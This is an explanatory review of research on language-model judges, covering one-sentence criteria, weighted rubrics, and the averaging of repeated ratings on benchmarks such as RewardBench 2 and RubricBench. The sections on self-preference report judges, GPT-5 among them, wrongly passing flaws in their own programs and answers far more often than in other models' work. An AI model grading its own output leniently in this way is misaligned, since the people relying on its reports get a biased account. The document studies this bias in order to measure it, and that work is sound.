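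With one rating, the same rough method puts the overall gain between zero and six points. Again, the true range should be narrower, so the criteria very probably help GPT-5.4. The 2.1-point gain with eight ratings is less certain, because its margin is about 2.5 points before allowing for the shared items. Results for GPT-5.4 mini provide some support, as it gained 2.3 points with eight ratings and improved in all five domains.

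GPT-5.4 got 51 precise instruction following items right with the criterion and 54 without it. This is the most surprising result, because this domain seemed to have the most to gain from a criterion. GPT-5.4 probably failed because it couldn't reliably detect violations while writing a short explanation with reasoning switched off, and apparently not because it needed to be told that constraints mattered. With eight ratings, the criterion is associated with about seven more correct items, but the margin of error is 11 points.

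Adding a sentence about factual accuracy gained GPT-5.4 only 1.5 points in factuality with one rating and 2.4 with eight. It should have helped much more if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors on items it had helped to label came largely from the general wording of the benchmark's prompts, as they seemed to. However, the prompt still included the general qualities, and Claude had compared all four answers side by side when labelling them.

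### Do the gains hold for Claude?

With one rating per answer, adding one sentence of task-specific criteria raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy from 72.3% to 74.1% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight ratings, the criteria raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points for Sonnet and 1.0 for Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3%.

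Lail and Markham conclude that the gains hold across providers. Overall accuracy rose for both Claude models, but the gains with eight ratings are too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet's gain of 0.7 points is about 12 items. It lost about 25 items in mathematics, so it must have gained about 37 elsewhere. Even if no other verdicts changed, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 16% of the time. Any other changes in both directions would make the evidence weaker.

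Haiku's gain of about 18 items would be statistically significant only if the two prompts produced different results on fewer than about 80 items, or 5% of the total. That seems unlikely for two sets of noisy ratings.

The fall in mathematics is much harder to dismiss. With eight ratings it is 13.7 points, and the margin of error is about 8 points even if we treat the two sets of results as independent. In the other four domains together, Sonnet gained about 2.4 points, compared with about 1.8 for GPT-5.4. So the criteria may suit Sonnet quite well, except for the one for mathematics.

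A developer who dropped the mathematics criterion for Sonnet and kept the rest would be choosing criteria after seeing the results, which Lail tried to avoid by fixing them in advance. The developer would need to test the revised set on new items to find out whether it works better.

If the five domains were weighted equally, the fall in mathematics alone would lower Sonnet's average by 2.7 points, enough to cancel its gain with eight ratings.

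It isn't clear why the mathematics criterion hurts Sonnet. The criterion may differ slightly from what the labels record. Malik and colleagues based their answer key for mathematics on final results, whereas the criterion also requires valid reasoning. A judge following it might take points off an answer that reaches the right result through a badly explained step. Sonnet might also have given more answers the same top score, which Lail and Markham count as an error.

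### Why would a criterion help?

Lail and Markham looked at how much the eight scores for a single answer varied. With the criteria, this spread stayed about the same, but the judge more often gave different answers different scores. They therefore think a criterion helps the judge tell answers apart but doesn't make its scores steadier.

Suppose a judge's scores for two answers differ by *d* points on average, and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the judge rates each answer *k* times, the probability that the better answer gets the higher mean score is

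Φ(*d*√*k* / (*σ*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ignores the rounding of scores to whole numbers. With a standard deviation of 1 and an average gap of half a point, the better answer wins 64% of the time with one rating. If a criterion widens the gap to one point, the better answer wins 76% of the time. With eight ratings, the figures are 84% and 98%.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces the effect of random variation, while a criterion changes the average gap between the two answers' scores. This would explain why the criteria still help GPT-5.4 after averaging, and why Sonnet's loss from the mathematics criterion grew from 7 points to 14 with more ratings. If a criterion makes the judge prefer the wrong answer by half a point on average, the right answer wins 36% of the time with one rating and only 16% with eight.

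An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score answers to a range of tasks from 1 to 5 and compared its scores with people's. The prompt included a reference answer and handwritten criteria longer than Lail's single sentence. Removing the criteria lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.67 to 0.59, but agreement among five repeated scores for the same answer stayed at 0.91.

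When the prompt had no reference answer, removing the criteria lowered the correlation from 0.64 to 0.49, about twice the drop seen when it had one. RewardBench 2 judges aren't given a reference answer either, so it would not have been surprising if Lail and Markham had found a larger effect.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, in tests on conversations, detailed instructions made judges' scores much more consistent across versions of the prompt but barely improved their ability to separate good answers from bad ones. Lail and Markham measured a different kind of consistency, between repeated calls with identical wording, but the two studies disagree about whether more explicit instructions help judges tell good answers from bad.

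Instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten recent models to mark 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the true answer in the prompt. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy. More detailed prompts rarely changed their accuracy, but with those prompts the share of errors in which a judge marked a wrong answer as correct fell by 28.9 percentage points.

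RewardBench 2 cannot detect a uniform change in scores. If a criterion made a judge take one point off every answer, the ranking would stay the same, but a company that releases only answers scoring at least 7 would release fewer of them.

### What if the judge doesn't know the task?

The main weakness of the experiment is that Lail and Markham knew which domain each item came from and could therefore give every mathematics item the mathematics criterion and every factuality item the factuality criterion. Ordinary chatbot conversations don't come with such labels, so someone must label the type of task or the judge must infer it.

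RewardBench 2 builds each domain around a particular kind of failure, so the domain label also largely reveals what is wrong with the three losing answers. But answers to a real request can fail in different ways. A user might ask for a proof in under 100 words, and one answer might contain a mathematical error while another runs to 150 words. The mathematics criterion would draw the judge's attention only to the error.

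How much this matters depends on how often the judge gets the wrong criterion and how much harm that does. Suppose the right criterion raises accuracy by *g* points and a wrong one lowers it by *h*. If a system picks the right criterion for a share *c* of requests, the average gain is

*cg* − (1 − *c*)*h*.

Lail did not run the judge with mismatched criteria, so the loss from a wrong criterion is a guess. If that loss is 5 points and the right criterion gains 3, as it does for GPT-5.4, the system breaks even when it picks the right criterion 63% of the time. At 90%, the average gain is 2.2 points. With Sonnet's gain of 0.7 points, the system would need to be right 88% of the time to break even.

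Such a test would also show whether the content of the sentence matters. Any additional instruction might make a judge read more carefully. Lail made a similar comparison for scored examples and found that an example from another domain helped about as much as one from the same domain. Lail did not test the criteria this way, so some of the 3-point gain could come from the longer prompt alone.

The objection matters less when a judge is used for only one task, or when a developer sorts the test prompts by hand before running the judge. A company that uses a judge only to check summaries of legal contracts, for example, already knows the task and can write a criterion for it. For a general chatbot, a developer could put all five criteria in the prompt and ask the judge to apply whichever fits, but that is a different prompt, and Lail's results don't show how well it would work.

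### Would another wording give the same result?

Lail wrote only one criterion per domain, so the results don't show how much the exact wording matters. Other experiments suggest it could matter a good deal. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models differently worded versions of the same judging instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt at a temperature close to zero, but averaged only 0.28 when they varied the wording of a prompt for rating open-ended answers from 1 to 10. No wording was consistently the best.

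That figure probably overstates the problem. Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 2 and 9. If one wording lowered every score by a point, measured agreement would fall sharply, but the best answer would still come first. Randomness can also lower agreement as much as wording does. When Subasic and colleagues repeated the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was only 0.39. Averaging several ratings reduces that randomness, but it cannot remove the effect of an unlucky wording.

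*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) separated the effect of wording from judges' inconsistency with themselves, using 25 judges. Each judge saw the same item under two wordings, and one of the wordings was repeated to measure how often the judge disagreed with itself. When judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, changing the wording reduced agreement by 18 points more than repeating it did. When they chose the better of two responses, the difference was 4.5 points.

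These changes in verdicts can cancel out. A new wording that corrects 40 verdicts and spoils 40 others leaves accuracy unchanged. But the gains from Lail's criteria are small enough that a slight imbalance could double or erase them. A stronger test would use several wordings of each criterion and report the average gain and how much it varied.

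## Do full rubrics help, and does it matter who writes them?

A rubric is a list of separate requirements that the judge checks one at a time, whereas Lail's criteria were single sentences of general advice. Whether a rubric improves accuracy depends heavily on who writes it. On *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of difficult answer pairs, GPT-5.1 picks the better answer 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote itself and 82.9% with one that people wrote. Other researchers have found that a judge's own rubrics can make it less accurate.

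### How a judge uses a rubric

A person or a model first writes requirements for the prompt, each with a yes-or-no answer, and gives each one a weight. The judge then reads an answer and decides which requirements it meets. Finally, a program adds up the weights of those requirements and divides by the total:

score = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the weight of requirement *k*, and *v*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also have items with negative weights, which take points off for faults and do not count towards the total in the denominator. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use weights of 5 for critical requirements, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.

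Suppose a user asks for a two-hour walking tour for elderly parents, in under 200 words. With those weights, a judge might mark two answers like this:

| Requirement | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The route avoids stairs and steep streets | 5 | Yes | No |
| There are regular places to sit | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| The tour takes about two hours | 3 | No | Yes |
| The answer has fewer than 200 words | 1 | No | Yes |
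| **Score** | | **8/12 = 0.67** | **7/12 = 0.58** |

Answer A meets only two requirements and B meets three, but A wins because its two have more total weight. The user never mentioned stairs or places to sit, so whoever wrote the rubric had to infer these two requirements, which matter most for elderly walkers.

### Rubrics written by people

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, including RewardBench 2 and PPE. For each prompt, two people independently wrote between two and ten requirements without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested the same judges with no rubric, with rubrics the judges generated and with the human-written rubrics.

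| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in the comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Even a small part of a human rubric helped. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human requirements per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

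These gains probably overstate how much human rubrics would help on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead judges, such as those in which the worse answer is much longer or better formatted. Such pairs explain how some judges could score below the 50% expected from guessing. They also ran several judge models and kept pairs on which the judges' reasoning contained at least two errors. Judges without a rubric therefore start from an unusually low score.

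Human-written rubrics are also expensive, because every prompt needs a new one. Most of the research is therefore about whether a model can write them instead.

### Rubrics written from the prompt alone

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the RubricBench comparison with five judges. The judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics they had written themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained eight points, while the largest Qwen3.5 model lost six. GPT-4o-mini's own rubrics raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in Zhang and colleagues' test but lowered it by 4.3 points in Sun and colleagues'. The two teams presumably prompted it differently.

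Rubrics can lower accuracy more on easier benchmarks, where judges score higher to begin with. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Its average accuracy across the benchmarks' categories fell from 87.0% without a rubric to 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 80.7%. Only two categories improved, including precise instruction following, which rose from 67.5% to 70.2%.

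*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found even larger losses. It compared several ways of producing a rubric, with the same model writing the rubric and judging the answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
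| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics that the models wrote from the prompt alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. Ties may explain part of the loss, because two answers that both meet every requirement in a vague rubric get the same score. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reports that such ties were common with general rubrics for medical questions.

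But self-written criteria sometimes help. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Max write criteria from the prompt and then rate each answer from 0 to 10. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. When it wrote new criteria for each answer, accuracy rose only to 78.8%, perhaps because it was then judging the four answers by different standards.

The result probably differed because Qwen3-Max's prompt let it adjust the score for anything the criteria had missed, so it could still rely on its overall impression of the answer. A strict sum of weights does not allow this. If a judge already does well without a rubric, it seems safer to treat a self-written list of criteria as guidance than to let the list determine the score.

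### Do sample answers and refinement help?

A model may write a better rubric after seeing how answers to the prompt differ. Shen and colleagues gave the model eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting rubrics always worked better than those written from the prompt alone, but in three of the four comparisons the judge still did slightly worse with them than with no rubric.

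Their full method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, refines the rubric in several steps:

1. The model drafts requirements from the prompt and the eight sample answers.
2. If more than two sample answers meet a requirement, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes requirements that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, along with near-duplicates.
4. The model repeats the splitting and filtering until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, usually 15.
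5. A formula sets the weights so that requirements that tend to go together do not dominate the score.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about 7 requirements to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy was 17.7 points higher than with no rubric. Much of this gain depended on sample answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 62.3%, a gain of only 6.7 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing another model's style of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini, a stronger model, often supplied them. GPT-4o could then have learned from the rubric what to look for in a problem it could not solve itself. This would be useful, but a developer with access to Gemini could just use it as the judge.

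The method has done much worse on RubricBench. Sun and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-OSS-120B and got 57.6%, compared with 55.2% with no rubric and 59.0% when the judge wrote its own. Tkachenko and colleagues got 58.7% with GPT-5.1 writing the rubrics and GPT-5 mini checking the answers. Their own refinement method, Rubricon, reached 59.8%, too close to 58.7% to tell the two apart. Their figures exclude pairs whose scores weren't clearly different.

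Rubricon reproduces expert rankings somewhat better than Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Tkachenko and colleagues scored answers from eight models with generated rubrics and with rubrics written by experts in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 for Rubricon and 0.39 for Recursive Rubric Decomposition. Both correlations are far from perfect, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

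Sun and colleagues got much closer to human rubrics by learning from preference data. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, asks a model what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one in thousands of labelled pairs. It collects the replies in a bank of about 1,000 requirements, then learns how much weight to give each and which ones suit a given prompt. The judge uses six of them for each new prompt. This is in effect a reward model with readable criteria, and it is trained with the usual reward-model loss, except that the weighted sum of the verdicts in favour of the better answer replaces the difference between two rewards.

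With this method, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost matching its 83.1% with human rubrics. The learned requirements also worked for four other judges, which scored between 77% and 82%. But the training data came from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the learned requirements could still reflect the tastes of HelpSteer3's annotators.

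On the three easier benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the learned rubrics, no real improvement on its 87.0% without a rubric. On RewardBench 2, the rubrics raised accuracy by 14 points on precise instruction following, where Lail's one-sentence criterion had not helped GPT-5.4, but lowered it by 11 points on safety.

### Why can a rubric make a judge worse?

A judge that strictly follows a rubric ignores anything the rubric leaves out. Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five rubric-writing methods with human-written ones. The methods found only 26% to 54% of the human requirements, and 54% to 76% of the requirements they wrote matched none of the human ones, though some of these extra requirements may still have been reasonable.

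Missing requirements matter most when the prompt contains explicit instructions. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge was right on 37% of instruction-following pairs when its rubric contained none of the experts' requirements, 64% when it contained two and 72% when it contained three. On chat prompts, the judge's accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% regardless of how many of these requirements the rubric contained.

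Examples can help a model include more of the requirements in its rubrics. Dhole and Agichtein had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for medical questions and compared them with physicians' rubrics. When the prompt included physicians' rubrics for similar questions, the model missed 41% of the requirements instead of 56%. The correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

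When Sun and colleagues gave all six selected requirements equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, the largest drop from any change they tried. Accuracy therefore depends on how the requirements are weighted as well as which ones are chosen.

A model writing a rubric can even get the sign of a weight wrong. Dhole and Agichtein print a rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote, without examples, for a case of a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. Five items have positive weights that add up to 17. The other five also describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, but their weights are negative and add up to −17, so an ideal answer that met all ten would score zero. Mistakes like this could explain why the average score was −0.04 under such rubrics, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics.

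Giving Qwen3-14B similar rubrics as examples made it repeat requirements more often. For the woman in labour, it wrote one item that awards 10 points for advising a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and another that deducts 10 for failing to stress the transfer. An answer that omits this advice therefore scores 20 points lower than one that includes it.

Shen and colleagues' theory shows why repetition matters. They treat each requirement as a noisy vote for one of the answers and derive an upper limit on the probability that the weighted total picks the wrong one. The limit falls as this ratio rises:

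(total weighted signal)² / (variance of the total).

Suppose *m* requirements have equal weights and are equally informative, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The ratio is then *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) times its value for a single requirement. With ten requirements, the ratio is ten times as high if their errors are independent, but only 1.8 times as high if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more requirements can't raise the ratio above twice its value for a single requirement.

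A model-written rubric can draw a judge's attention away from correctness. In one RubricBench example, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic. With the model's rubric, the judge preferred an answer that assumed a 3% rate and calculated a total over one that asked for the missing information.

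The same thing can happen with harmful requests. A model may write a rubric that rewards fulfilling the request, so a proper refusal fails most of it. On RubricBench's safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% when it used one method to write its own rubrics and 91% when it used human-written ones. There are only about 80 such pairs, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

**Excessive strictness.** More requirements also give a good answer more chances to fail. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested judges on reports known to be correct. The judges passed at least 95.8% of these reports when using six handwritten checks, but at most 4.2% when using checks written by a model. With only the first four of the model's checks, they passed 20.8%. Changing the judge or the layout of the checklist made little difference. Without a checklist, every judge passed all the correct reports, but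 Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding.

Adding detail to a human-written rubric does not necessarily improve it either. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that agreement fell when language models elaborated on such rubrics.

A judge can apply even a good rubric badly. In one RubricBench case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code that the human-written rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Having a program add up the weights would prevent this particular mistake, but only if the weights were right.

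### Rubrics for one pair of answers

A rubric can also be written for a particular pair of answers. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge first lists the important differences between the two answers. It uses general guidelines to turn these into weighted criteria, then compares the answers on each one from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). A program calculates the weighted average of these scores. The judge does this with the answers in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two results agree.

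In the walking tour example, both answers include places to sit, so the judge would drop that requirement. It might give answer A a 2 for avoiding stairs (weight 5), a −1 for taking too long (weight 3), and a −1 for its length (weight 1). The weighted average is (10 − 3 − 1)/9 = 0.67, a clear win for A.

This avoids wasting requirements on qualities that the answers share, and it records how large each difference is. Jia and colleagues tested the parts of the system on RewardBench 2 with a Qwen3 model as the judge:

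| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 86.2% |
| Answers scored separately | 86.1% |
| Original guidelines, before refinement | 85.4% |

The general guidelines matter at least as much as seeing the two answers. Jia and colleagues refined them automatically by testing changes on about 2,000 human-labeled pairs, none from the benchmarks. However, they do not report how the same judge does without a rubric, so the table does not show how much the system adds overall.

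Pair-specific rubrics may also be less useful elsewhere. *SoK* describes a test on US law exams in which comparing answers with a rubric was no better than scoring each answer separately with one. A judge that sees both answers before writing the criteria could choose criteria that justify its initial preference. Because the criteria change from pair to pair, the scores can't be used to judge whether an answer is good enough to release.

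The system works poorly when the judge cannot check the requirements. With the small Qwen3-8B as the judge, it scored 92.9% on mathematics but 26.9% on precise instruction following, barely above chance.

### Do judges still favour their own answers?

Judges often favour answers they wrote themselves, a tendency known as self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that clear yes-or-no requirements do not prevent this.

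They used two benchmarks on which a program can check every requirement, so the right verdict is known. For each judge, they measured how often it wrongly marked failed requirements as met, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of the failures in its own answers and 4% of those in unrelated models' answers, the ratio is 1.5.

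On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. The effect was much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge predicts whether a program will pass each of a series of tests. GPT-5's ratio there was 20. It was right about 97% of the tests overall, so these errors were rare, but they were heavily concentrated in its own programs.

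Pombal and colleagues compared programs that were about equally hard to judge, because GPT-5's failures might be harder to spot than those of weaker models. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and the easiest group contained none of its programs. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell from 6 overall to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its apparent bias.

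A model that misinterprets a problem when it writes a program is likely to misinterpret it again when it checks the program, even if it doesn't recognise the program as its own. A more precise rubric would not correct that mistake.

Self-preference can also change a model's score when the requirements are subjective. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than expected from its general leniency, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. The larger of the two Llama 4 models showed no bias toward itself. These figures are less certain than those from the programming tests because the standard for comparison was a majority vote of five models, including that Llama model and models related to GPT-5 and Gemma.

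*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias when eight models ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, which persisted for seven of the eight judges. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would do little to prevent it.

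Judges may also prefer model-written text more generally. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models wrote a missing section of a good academic paper. The sections by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than the experts' originals, both with ordinary judges and with model-written rubrics. With rubrics optimised on examples of expert writing, the originals scored higher, including on new papers. But these rubrics were optimised to rank the human text first, so the result does not show that they would be better at comparing two model-written texts.

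Rubrics seem to reduce self-preference compared with asking a judge to choose between two answers. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, judges were much more biased when they compared answers directly than when they used a rubric, but judges giving a single overall score were about as biased as those using a rubric. The Open Rubric System compares answers directly, so it could reintroduce some of the bias. A majority vote of five judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

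## What does averaging repeated calls to one judge change?

Averaging gives the same judge the same prompt several times and takes the mean of its ratings. In Lail and Markham's tests on RewardBench 2, averaging eight ratings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 3.0 for adding a criterion alone. But averaging reduces only random variation, so if a judge consistently prefers the wrong answer, extra calls make the wrong choice more certain.

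### Why does the same answer get different scores?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens more strongly. Suppose a judge at temperature 1 is about to write its score, with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. At temperature 0.5 the chances become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the judge should always write 8.

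Most judges write a short explanation before the score, and the randomness starts in that explanation. If it first mentions a missing step in the response, the score will probably be lower than if it first mentions the response's clear layout.

A judge's scores can vary between calls even at temperature 0. Small rounding differences on the provider's servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of its explanation then differs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models score 15 exam answers three times each at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively consistent, but the average standard deviation of scores for the same answer was 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

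In Lail and Markham's data, when GPT-5.4 scores the same answer repeatedly at temperature 1, the standard deviation of its scores averages about 0.3 points. A judge that gives an 8 on nine calls out of ten and a 7 on the other has the same spread. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for two older, smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan also had these two models compare 29 pairs of answers directly, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. This instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs, with a median of about 5% but more than a quarter of pairs above 20%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which made the pairs hard to judge. The order of the two answers also varied between calls, so some of the changes may come from position rather than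 chance.

### Noise and bias

The score that a judge gives an answer on call *j* can be written as

*s*ⱼ = *q* + *b* + *e*ⱼ.

Here *q* is the score the answer deserves and *b* is the judge's bias on that answer, meaning the gap between *q* and the average the judge would give over a very large number of calls. The last term, *e*ⱼ, is noise. It differs from call to call, averages zero and has variance *σ*². If the calls are independent, the mean of *k* scores has an expected squared error of

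*b*² + *σ*²/*k*.

If a judge has a bias of 0.5 points and a noise standard deviation of 0.6, the squared error is 0.61 for one call and 0.295 for the average of eight. Averaging more calls can't reduce it below 0.25, the square of the bias.

A judge's bias can change the ranking only if it varies between answers, as when the judge gives extra credit for length.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how large these parts are in essay marking. Twelve models each scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times, at a temperature of 0.7. Noise between calls made up 7.8% of the total variance in scores. Differences in how severely judges marked overall made up 16.7%, and individual judges favouring or marking down particular essays made up 14.3%.

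When one judge ranks a set of essays, its severity affects them all equally, so only its noise and its essay-specific leanings disturb the ranking. On Sunkavalli's figures, averaging eight calls would remove about 31% of that disturbance, and averaging an unlimited number would remove 35%. Even these percentages probably overstate the benefit of averaging, because a mistake that all twelve models share doesn't show up as a difference between judges.

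Sunkavalli concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average offset helped more with the severity problem, reducing the typical error from 191 to 160 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The error remained large because this correction doesn't remove a judge's biases on particular essays.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores each of two answers either 7 or 8. It gives the better answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and the worse answer an 8 with probability 0.4. The long-run averages are 7.6 and 7.4, so the judge scores the better answer higher on average, but only by 0.2 points.

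With one call per answer, the better answer wins only if it gets an 8 and the other gets a 7, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. More calls give these results:

| Result | One call per answer | Mean of 8 calls | Mean of 32 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins | 36% | 72% | 93% |
| Tie | 48% | 14% | 3% |
| Worse answer wins | 16% | 14% | 4% |

Averaging eight calls doubles the share of wins, almost entirely by turning ties into wins, but hardly reduces the share of losses. Losses become rare only with many more calls, because the gap between the two averages is small.

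Now suppose that the better answer is shorter and the judge favors long answers. The probabilities are reversed, so the better answer gets an 8 only 40% of the time and the worse answer gets one 60% of the time. Scoring each answer once picks the worse answer 36% of the time. Averaging eight scores per answer raises that to 72%, and averaging 32 raises it to 93%. Getting the same verdict repeatedly therefore shows only that the judge has a stable preference, not that the verdict is correct.

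As the number of averaged calls grows, a judge's accuracy approaches the share of items on which the right answer has the highest long-run average score. Averaging therefore raises accuracy when the judge favors the right answer on most of the items it is unsure about.

### Results for one to eight calls

Lail and Markham reported accuracy for each number of calls from one to eight, using the standard prompt at temperature 1. The table shows five of the eight results.

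| Judge | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging eight calls raises accuracy by 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, so part of each gain comes from breaking ties.

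All three models get almost 70% of their gain from the first three calls. This is roughly what we'd expect from the formula for noise, since averaging three calls removes two-thirds of the noise variance and averaging eight removes seven-eighths. The models keep improving after the third call, but more slowly. Nano gains another six points by the eighth.

The smaller models have more errors to correct, and averaging corrects enough of them that nano with eight calls matches GPT-5.4 with one. On precise instruction following, nano scored 26% with one rating, which looked like guessing, but 42% with eight, close to GPT-5.4's 45%. Guessing would approach only 25% as ties disappeared. Nano could apparently detect some broken constraints, but the effect on its scores was too small to show in a single rating.

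Averaging does not make the models equivalent. With eight calls each, nano is still ten points behind GPT-5.4. Mini chose the same winner as GPT-5.4 65.1% of the time with one call, 77.5% with five, and 78.7% with eight. Lail and Markham could not tell whether the remaining disagreement was systematic or noise. Since it had almost stopped shrinking, much of it is probably systematic.

### Is it better to set the temperature to 0?

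Developers often set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable scores. With a single call, temperature made little difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy, which stayed between 71% and 73% at all four temperatures that Lail and Markham tried. Averaging eight calls gave an accuracy of 77.1% at temperature 0 and 81.5% at temperature 1.

The gain at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%, is surprising because averaging eight identical replies would have had no effect, so the replies must have differed often enough to affect the result. They presumably differed less than at temperature 1, which made their mean a poorer estimate of the judge's long-run average. A developer who averages eight calls loses about four percentage points of accuracy by choosing temperature 0 over temperature 1.

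Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge more consistent, but it can still repeat the same mistake. In Yagubyan's results, the share of verdicts that went against the judge's majority fell at temperature 0 from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

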